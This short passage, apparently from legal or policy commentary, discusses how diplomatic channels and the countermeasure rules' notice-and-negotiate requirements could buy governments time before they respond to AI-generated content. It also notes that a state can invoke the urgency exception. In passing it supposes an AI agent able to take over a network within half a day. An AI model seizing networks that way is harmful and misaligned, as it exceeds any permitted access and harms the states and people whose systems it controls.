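Time may be the most valuable thing a channel between governments can provide. Dong recalls that one of Khrushchev's messages to Kennedy during the Cuban Missile Crisis took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode, and proposes that governments take a few hours to consult before responding politically to AI-generated content. The rules on countermeasures already create a pause by requiring a state to make a demand, give notice and offer to negotiate. But a state can easily invoke the exception for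 urgent measures against an agent that can take over a network in half a day, and the state under attack initially decides for itself whether the matter is urgent.
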